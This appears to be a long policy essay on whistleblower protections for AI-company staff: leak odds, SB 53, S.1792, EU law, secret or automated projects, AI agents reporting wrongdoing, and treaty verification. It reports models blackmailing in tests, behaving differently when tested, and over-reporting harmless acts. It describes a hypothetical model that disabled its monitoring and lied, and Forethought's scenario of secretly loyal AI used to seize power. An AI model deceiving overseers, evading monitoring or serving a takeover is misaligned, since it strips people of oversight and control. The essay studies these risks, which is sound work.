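This is the formula for the chance of a leak, with mistaken judgement in place of a general willingness to talk. It implies that a large staff makes it harder to keep both dangerous secrets and secrets that ought to stay hidden.

Fear of dismissal counteracts the curse because it makes people speak only when they expect disclosure to do a lot of good. Suppose each insider now discloses only if they estimate a benefit of more than one unit. The table compares a harmful disclosure, whose true value is -1, with a beneficial one, whose true value is +1.

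| Chance that somebody discloses | One person knows | Ten people know |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no fear | 15.9% | 82.2% |
| Harmful, with fear | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| Beneficial, no fear | 84.1% | over 99.9% |
| Beneficial, with fear | 50.0% | 99.9% |

Fear prevents most of the mistakes and hardly any of the useful warnings when ten people know, but it cuts the chance of a useful warning from 84% to 50% when only one person does. Punishing leaks therefore does the most damage in small, compartmentalised projects, which are the most likely to be hiding something dangerous. Colleagues also influence one another, so a real group of ten will behave more like a smaller one.

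Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg don't rule out acting alone, but they propose that someone in this position should give weight to the fact that others with the same information have held back, and should talk to them or defer to the group where possible. This is good advice for a researcher considering publishing a model's design. But compartmentalisation may keep the researcher from learning what colleagues think, and if those colleagues fear losing their jobs, their silence is weak evidence that they think disclosure would be harmful.

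The curse applies to AI companies as well as their staff. If five companies each consider a dangerous training method and judge it as the insiders do in the example, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly go ahead. The most optimistic company's decision then affects everyone else, and it may be as hard to reverse as a leak. An insider who discloses the plan could be correcting the company's unilateral mistake, but could also be making another.

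### Can an insider warn people without revealing the design?

An insider can often report a danger without explaining how the model works. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor but did not publish its design. An employee with the test results could have given them to a government official with a security clearance, who could have asked for more if necessary. American intelligence staff, who handle secrets at least as sensitive, can take concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees instead of a newspaper.

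A cleared recipient also adds a second judgement. When very few people know a secret, an independent recipient prevents mistakes about as well as the threat of dismissal does, and stops fewer useful warnings. In the example with one insider, suppose the insider is unafraid, but the warning goes further only if a recipient, judging independently with the same accuracy, agrees. A harmful disclosure then gets through 2.5% of the time, about the same as when the insider is afraid. A beneficial one gets through 71% of the time, compared with 50% under fear.

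But the recipient has to be competent and willing to act, and official channels can be too slow, as they were for Szilard's petition to Truman. The recipient may also need to see the design if that is what makes the model dangerous. Each additional person who sees it could leak it or have it stolen by a spy, and governments aren't always careful. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

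AI staff would also need to know they could make such a report without losing their jobs. A federal bill that would protect them from retaliation was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

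## Which disclosures does the law protect?

American employees can often claim some protection against retaliation if they report that their company is breaking the law, but usually not if they report conduct that is dangerous and legal. In 44 states people can sue an employer who fires them for acting in the public interest, but courts have required them to identify a specific statute that the employer broke, according to Wilson and colleagues. An AI researcher may be unable to name one, as "A Right to Warn" argued in 2024.

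Congress has tended to protect whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989 and, later, the airlines. The 1989 law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that private-sector protections are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. A government scientist could therefore have more protection for reporting a dangerous AI model than an engineer at the company that built it.

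Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger, or by outlawing the dangerous conduct so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. California has done some of both.

### What California made reportable

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No developer covered by the law may make a materially false or misleading statement about such risks. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

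These duties make some broken promises illegal. If a company's framework says it will run a certain safety test and managers quietly skip it, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry, already protected such reports. But a company can drop the test legally by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

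SB 53 separately protects reports of danger, whether or not the company has broken a rule. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

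- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that might kill 40 people falls below the threshold, as does one that might contribute to a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by AI agents, but to meet the threshold, an employee who foresaw it would still have needed grounds to think that such an attack could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

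Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as much narrower than the federal standard of a substantial and specific danger. They're right about reports of danger, but they leave out that SB 53 also protects employees who report a breach of its safety duties, without requiring them to show that anyone could die.

### Who can report, and to whom

SB 53's protection for reporting danger covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing a death after its developer loses control of it. That would include someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who notices that a large share of the company's computers is doing work nobody will explain. Secrets often come out through people who weren't part of the project, and they would typically have only the general law to protect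 them. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees either.

SB 53 protects a covered employee only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't included, so a safety researcher at OpenAI who told METR about a catastrophic danger couldn't rely on this protection. Neither is the Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who reported to the wrong state agency might have to rely on the general law, which requires a violation.

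Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so the law gives its staff regular updates that the company hadn't promised. But the law doesn't require directors to act on the reports.

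Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still calls the secure channel a step forward, along with the requirement to tell staff about their rights. However, the law lets employees use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest worry and thin evidence can therefore file a report, but could lose SB 53's protection if managers worked out who sent it.

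### How an employee would win in California

SB 53 helps most when a company may have both a good and a bad reason for firing someone, the problem that made the OpenAI dismissals so hard to judge. The employee first has to show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee for legitimate reasons even without the report.

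Suppose managers fire a safety researcher who reported a dangerous model to them and also used an unapproved messaging app. The law requires the company to prove that it would have fired her even if she hadn't reported the model, and the company holds the evidence that will decide this. It will struggle if 30 colleagues used the same app and kept their jobs, but it will probably win if it had already fired three people who used the app and hadn't raised any concerns.

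A judge can also order temporary relief before the case is decided, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant it. The order stays in effect during an appeal. This could matter more to an AI researcher than eventual damages, because colleagues might see the person back at work within weeks instead of hearing about a settlement years later. The section provides for attorney's fees, but an employee has to seek damages under other state laws.

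From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports his office has reviewed. The employee reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though he may pass them to the legislature, the Governor or the federal government. The annual report should give outsiders their first official figures on how often AI staff use such a route. A low number could mean that staff see few dangers or that they are afraid to report them.

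SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it could be weaker when a developer works for the government.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law already covered a broader range of disclosures than California's. Wilson and colleagues note that it protects reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, without requiring proof that the employer broke a law. It isn't limited to safety staff or to disasters above a certain size. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent.

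Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among the states, but since 2025 Illinois has also protected employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI lab employee's rights can therefore depend on which office they work in. An employee in New York would have a claim that a teammate in San Francisco who saw the same test result would lack.

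New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are safety laws aimed at frontier developers. They expand what an employee can report as a violation. They matter less to someone reporting a danger that breaks no law, because both states' general laws already protect that person.

### Securities law and trade secrets

In 2024, OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked Rule 21F-17, a federal rule that forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule just by asking staff to sign an agreement that impedes such communication. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology firm, paid the SEC $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff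 give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's staff later alleged that their company had also required them to give up such rewards.

To use this rule for a safety concern, an employee has to present it as a concern about investors. The OpenAI complaint did this by arguing that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument fails against a company that makes no commitments, because it can't have misled anyone about them, however dangerous its models are. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. As the law requires companies to say more about safety, securities law will apply more often when they don't do what they said.

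Protection against retaliation has more gaps than the rule against gagging employees. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the SEC, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it doesn't protect someone who has complained only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does cover internal complaints about shareholder fraud, but mainly at publicly traded companies. It would become much more useful to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic once those companies listed their shares.

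Employees also worry about being sued for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives them immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Wilson and colleagues think this largely addresses the concern that whistleblowers will help competitors, because the immunity doesn't cover telling a rival or the press. They add that a finding of danger may not be a trade secret.

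But the immunity applies only when the purpose of the disclosure is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover an engineer who gives an official the design of a model that is dangerous but legal. The employment laws have the same gap, so the engineer could face a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

### What the federal bill would change

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would protect reports of dangers nationwide, even when the dangers break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not their job involves safety. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors, but the original text already included them.

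The bill covers a much wider range of employers than SB 53 because it has no minimum for computing power or revenue. Almost any business that develops or uses AI could fall under it. The bill wouldn't protect unpaid advisers, since an employer has to be paying the person. An embedded evaluator from METR would have a similar problem, because METR pays its own staff. An AI company that retaliated by withdrawing the evaluator's access wouldn't be acting as their employer.

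An "AI violation" is either any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. SB 53 is a California law, so a lab that broke its safety framework wouldn't commit an AI violation merely by breaching SB 53.

This second part closes the gap, but more narrowly than it first appears, because it covers the employer's failure to respond to a danger and not the danger itself. A tester who discovers that a model can help make a biological weapon and calls a federal agency the same day might be reporting a danger that nobody has yet had time to respond to. The tester's claim would be stronger a month later, if managers had read the result and done nothing. The bill protects people who reasonably but wrongly believe there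 has been a violation, which reduces the tester's risk but doesn't remove it.

Sayidali and colleagues say courts have never read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe, which is a real advantage over SB 53. But in cases about federal employees, judges have asked how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. By those criteria, a log showing that a particular model disabled its monitoring last week would be a strong disclosure, while Jacob Coxon's warning that companies are gambling with everyone's lives would be a weak one, even if he turned out to be right.

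The bill covers theft separately, under "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. This almost exactly matches what Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had warned OpenAI's board about in his memo on foreign spies. The definition doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone acquiring it, so an employee worried about that would have to show an AI violation.

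Protected reports can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who can supervise the employee or deal with the misconduct. Journalists are not on this list either.

### Remedies, deadlines and contracts

An employee who wins under S.1792 gets their job back with the seniority they would have had, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For example, an engineer with a hypothetical salary of $400,000 who is out of work for 18 months would lose $600,000 in salary and receive $1.2 million before interest and other damages. If she also lost unvested shares worth $3 million, the result would depend on how a court treated them, because the bill has no provision on equity. Many AI researchers would recover most of their loss or very little of it depending on that treatment.

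She would first have to file her complaint with the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. This limit addresses the kind of delay seen in aviation, where Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

Before going to court, the bill requires an employee to complain to the Department of Labor, which follows the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law. That law gives employees 90 days to complain, and the bill sets no different period for this step, so someone who waited a year might well have lost the right to sue. Legal 500 highlights the bill's six-year period for bringing a claim, which could badly mislead an employee because it applies only to going to court. For that stage, the bill sets limits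 of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts, and it bars any case after ten years.

Employers couldn't use a contract to take away any of these rights, or force an employee into private arbitration first. The ban on retaliation also covers the terms of "post-employment", which could help a former employee whose old company threatened their shares. But unlike SB 53 and the SEC's rule, the bill doesn't directly ban gagging clauses in contracts, so staff who don't know that a clause is unenforceable may still obey it.

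Wilson and colleagues support S.1792, but it lacks several provisions they would want in an ideal law. It doesn't require companies to inform staff of their rights, protect people who report that a company has broken its public commitments, or explicitly permit sharing trade secrets with oversight bodies. The bill also offers no reward, as Legal 500 notes, although the healthcare cases that Dyck and colleagues studied suggest that money persuades many employees to come forward.

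A company could reasonably object that "appropriately respond" gives managers little idea of what they have to do, and that researchers disagree in good faith about which dangers are real. But the bill only stops the company from punishing the person who reported a danger, and doesn't penalize it for choosing the wrong response. The main drawback of the vague wording is therefore that some mistaken warnings would reach officials.

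### Why the bill is still pending

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Senator Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 had recorded no further action there as of May 2026. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Another AI bill had met the same difficulty that month when Senator Rand Paul blocked a proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid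 debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That objection has less force against S.1792, which sets no requirements for how models are built and might help Congress learn about the technology.

Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late November lawmakers were still arguing over the final bill's contents, though the attention was on chip exports to China.

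If neither route works, S.1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Four of the bill's seven sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt it.

Congress could also weaken employees' existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the office of one co-author of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI models, as saying it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a federal law cancelled California's safety duties without replacing them, breaking a safety framework would no longer be illegal, and a report about it would lose its protection. The Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan,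 has since been reworking the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the bill itself.

### Europe's wider protection

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sometimes protects employees who take a warning to the press. It sets minimum rules that each member country writes into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

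The directive covers former employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach. If the employer then harms them, it must prove it had another, justified reason. Contracts can't waive these rights, and revealing a trade secret is lawful when necessary to expose the breach.

A whistleblower may go straight to the authorities without telling the company. For the most capable general-purpose models, the authority is the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2025 the office opened an encrypted online tool through which people can report suspected breaches in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions.

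A person may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public without waiting if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of law, but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. However, it also counts technically lawful conduct as a breach if that conduct defeats the purpose of a rule. This could protect people who report on models a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties largely concern models on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point, so a company might hide a dangerous model without clearly breaking the act. Some countries go further than the directive. French law, for example,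 also protects reports of a threat to the public interest.

Since July 1999, UK law has protected workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. They can tell their employer or an official body on a government list, and can also go to the press, but under much stricter conditions. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so a worker at Google DeepMind in London would have to find a listed body whose remit covers the problem.

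### One engineer, three conversations

Suppose a large AI company uses an unreleased model to write its own code. In a safety test, the model turned off its monitoring and lied about it. The company promised in its published framework to stop using any model that does this, but executives keep using the model and tell nobody outside the company. An engineer who maintains the servers finds the test log. She tells her manager, then a regulator, and finally a journalist.

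| Whom she tells | California now | Under S.1792, if it passes | In an EU country now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected, because the company broke its framework | Probably protected | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a breach of the AI Act |
| A regulator | Protected for the same reason | Probably protected; a member of Congress would also do | Protected on the same condition, even if she skips the manager |
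| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the regulator fails to act in time, or in an emergency |

In California, the engineer's protection depends entirely on the framework. She maintains servers, so she probably isn't one of the safety staff who can report a danger even when it involves no violation. If the framework had made no promise about this kind of failure, she might have no violation to report and no protection, even at the first conversation. A colleague who ran the safety test would still have some protection, but only if they had reasonable cause to think the model could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes.

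S.1792 would treat the two colleagues alike, with or without the promise. The executives have known about the result and carried on, so the engineer can more easily argue that they failed to respond appropriately. In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to an unreleased model, but she doesn't have to be right about this as long as her belief is reasonable.

Federal trade-secret immunity should cover her if she gives the log to California's Attorney General in confidence to show that the company broke its framework. It wouldn't cover her if she didn't suspect a violation, or if she gave the log to the journalist, even if she did suspect one.

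Talking to the press can also weaken her position on the first two conversations. A Californian company that wants to fire her for going to the Attorney General can now say that it is firing her for going to the press. It still has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but it has a good chance because many companies would dismiss anyone who gave a reporter an internal test log. In the United States, her safest way to reach the public is to do it without anyone finding out it was her. One AI employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote similarly thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, though they would have preferred a proper channel.

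European law allows her to go to the journalist, but outside an emergency she has to wait at least three months for the authorities to respond first. By then the company might have announced the model or replaced it.

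## Would insiders still be a check on a state project or one staffed by AI?

An engineer at a private AI company can warn officials who have power over her employer. If a government ran the project in secret, those officials might be her employer, and she could go to prison for telling anyone else. If AI systems did most of the work, the project might not need her. As far as the public knows, neither has happened yet, but governments have hidden large weapons programmes before, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research.

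### What classification changes

A company can fire an employee who leaks and sue them. The US government can also prosecute if it has classified the information. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Prosecutors charged Snowden under this law in 2013, and he has lived in Russia since.

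Even a small chance of prison can change an insider's decision. The employee in the earlier example valued stopping a dangerous project at 100, and spoke up because the expected gain was 30 and the expected loss was 24. A 10% chance of a prison sentence that they value at −500 would raise the expected loss to 74. They would then stay silent unless they thought their chance of stopping the project was above 74%.

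Staff on a classified project also need a security clearance, and an agency can get rid of a critic by withdrawing it, which ends the person's job and rules out similar ones. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review whether such a decision was justified. Later rules forbid agencies from using clearances to punish whistleblowers, but employees mostly rely on other officials to enforce those rules.

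Criminal secrecy laws can also apply to people who have never worked for the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private researcher. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this "born secret" rule as a precedent for restricting research into AI that would far exceed human abilities. They want to stop that research, but a government racing to build the technology could use a similar law to hide its work. Staff at a private lab who described a model to a journalist would then risk prison as well as their jobs. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional.

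### Officials who can still listen

An insider on a classified American project could still go to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency, or to the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law protects intelligence staff and contractors who tell them about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the law leaves enforcement to the President, who would probably support the project.

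Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of AGI. She finds it unclear how well existing law would protect the staff. A 2013 law covers government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, but exempts work for the intelligence agencies. Because experts disagree widely about AI risks, she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

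She would also give staff ways to object without leaking. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panelists are ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. In an AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case so that the panel never learned who had raised it. This would be a much stronger process than the review by OpenAI's Compliance team. However, if only four people had seen a test result, using a surrogate would do little to hide who had objected.

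Hastings-Woodhouse would even let junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line. A pause of more than an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people the longer it lasted, and a board with legal authority from Congress would have the final say. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, but thinks the approval requirement would limit the damage. The larger difficulty is that the project's leaders would have to set up the system and respect it, and leaders who wanted to hide a danger would have good reason not to.

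Official channels are least useful when the officials at the other end have already approved the project. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about a secret NSA surveillance programme, sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter raising concerns about it. Rockefeller said he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff, and the programme continued. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned publicly that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted its surveillance powers, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant. Either senator would have learned little from an insider who told him the surveillance existed.

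An insider might have more effect by showing officials that they have been misled. Kokotajlo expects a President whom the project has already briefed to see a whistleblower as a traitor, and that seems most likely if the whistleblower reveals only what the President already knows. A President who approved an AGI project believing its models were under control might react very differently to logs showing that they weren't. Project leaders can deceive their own government, as Soviet officials did when they gave Gorbachev a misleading account of Biopreparat. But the insider would have to get past the people responsible for the deception, who may control access to the President.

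### When fewer people need to know

Secrecy laws make insiders less likely to talk, and automation reduces their number. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that outperformed human experts could replace these people and be loyal to a single leader.

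In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces buy weapons that run on these systems, and he uses them to seize power. Forethought argues that no other human would have to know. A small group could also use AI to develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

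Forethought is describing systems far more capable than any that existed when it wrote. The plan is also easiest to expose at the beginning, because the chief executive has to replace the researchers while they are still there to notice. In another of the report's scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits on the AI system that will replace senior staff, and managers overrule them, saying the limits would harm productivity. Those engineers may be the last people who can warn anyone, but at that stage they could report only a disagreement about productivity.

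Even a company that wasn't planning a coup could use automation to hide an intelligence explosion, which some researchers expect. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve AI so quickly that within months they far exceeded human abilities. The company might fear that the government would shut it down or that competitors would speed up. AI workers would make the secret much easier to keep, because they can't meet a journalist after work, and the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. Human employees would resent such treatment, and many would leave.

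A few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers while their former colleagues moved to ordinary products, which would avoid a wave of departures that might reveal the project. The company could also use AI to search employees' messages for signs of a leak and keep likely dissenters off the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of the 287 had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 25%, compared with 1% for a team of ten.

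### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's own figures show rapid automation. The company said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervise the work.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

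These figures measure how much work AI does, not how many people know about it. If Claude writes an engineer's code and she reviews it, she still knows what the code is for. She may see more of the project than before, because she can oversee several pieces of work at once. Automation weakens the check only when the company stops needing people to understand what it is doing, and neither company claims to have reached that point.

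Even a fully automated project would be hard to hide completely. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre containing the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that one with more than 100,000 would be hard to hide. But a satellite can't show whether the chips are serving customers or designing a new model. Baker and colleagues say that even measuring the site's power use would give only a rough idea of what the chips were doing. A company with a large public business could therefore do secret research in data centres that everyone knows about.

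Investors and suppliers would also have to know something, but investors may only need to hear that the company has valuable products, and the company could keep selling weaker models. Suppliers know more about the hardware than about its use. One expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval, so many people would find out. That would help expose a company that tampered with its chips, but not one that ran secret research on standard ones.

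Rival intelligence services would also be watching, but a rival that discovered the project might prefer to copy it quietly, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. If the intelligence explosion took only a few months, the public might learn of it too late.

For now, boasting about automation helps AI companies attract investors and staff. A future whistleblower who said "our AI is speeding up our research" would therefore sound like a company announcement. The whistleblower would need logs or internal messages to show that something had changed.

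### Could an AI system report its own developer?

If AI systems replace a project's staff, they might also take over the role of whistleblower. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. It also calls for a way to verify their reports and for safeguards against false reports and people who try to manipulate the system.

Some models already try to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that uses AI agents to test other models. When Anthropic applied it to 14 leading models, whistleblowing was among the behaviours it drew out. In these tests, each model worked as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation. It received a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in the files.

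Anthropic found that whether a model reported depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. In a secret project, the leaders would be complicit and would also write the instructions. Models sometimes tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects the models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

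Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made its test scenarios more realistic to reduce this problem. Even so, a model that reports an invented company in a test might not report a real one.

False reports from AI agents could far outnumber true ones. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in a month, ten of which involve real wrongdoing. If the agents report 90% of the real cases and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, they will produce nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about eight true reports and one false one, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Another copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so the second check should come from a different model or a person.

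A company could probably train its models not to blow the whistle on it. Leading models resorted to blackmail in some tests, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in those tests. Developers could presumably reduce whistleblowing in the same way. They might have an innocent reason to do so, since few customers would want an assistant that might accuse them of a crime over a misunderstanding.

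Baker and colleagues propose requiring developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help break an agreement and to try to report any violation. They concede that people could remove this training, but point out that those people could then blow the whistle themselves. This reply fails if a leader can order obedient AI systems to remove the training, as in Forethought's scenario. The safeguard has to be in place before the obedient systems exist, and every later generation of systems has to keep it.

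Nobody knows whether developers can build such a lasting safeguard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider training AI systems to refuse to help violate a treaty. They think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for future ones. Their overall estimate is one to 100 years, which they mark with a question mark.

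Training a model to refuse is safer than training it to contact outsiders, because a mistaken refusal delays some work while a mistaken accusation may ruin someone's reputation. The model could send its concerns to an embedded evaluator, who could check them before anyone else got involved. The company would still have to agree to this. As AI Futures Project notes, a tiny group of company leaders and officials might decide whether an AGI should ever defy them and alert the public, even though they are the people it would be reporting.

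### Insiders as a check on a treaty

Human insiders might be more useful if another government had a right to hear from them. Beri and Baker suggest that whistleblowers could help enforce international agreements on AI, along with controls on chip exports. Countries that agreed to limit AI development would still suspect one another of cheating, and inspectors might never see a project inside a military base.

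Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify such an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to chips, and need more research before anyone could rely on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge whistleblower programmes and interviews to be highly feasible within a year. But these methods may still be unreliable, because a government could cheat with a small group of loyal people whom it watched closely.

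The most practical proposal from Baker and colleagues is to make meetings with inspectors routine. A government that expects leaks may monitor its researchers' phones and computers, so even an encrypted message might not be safe. Under the proposal, an agreement would require relevant employees to visit a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their employer couldn't tell who had said something. This applies Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea that routine investigations protect the people who talk.

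During the visit, an employee could read what their employer had told the inspectors about the employee's work and say whether it was true. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither would see the screen. The inspectors could therefore learn that a declaration was false without learning how the model worked. If the employer sent impostors or left people out, everyone it sent would know of another deception they could reveal. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum and financial rewards. Inspectors could limit the rewards to claims they had independently confirmed.

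In November 2025, Scher and colleagues put some of these ideas into a draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and the most dangerous research. They point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from their own government. Their whistleblower article would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. It would cancel any contract that forbade the disclosure, provide confidential ways to report, and require countries to offer asylum and safe travel. A country that punished a whistleblower would violate the agreement and could face sanctions.

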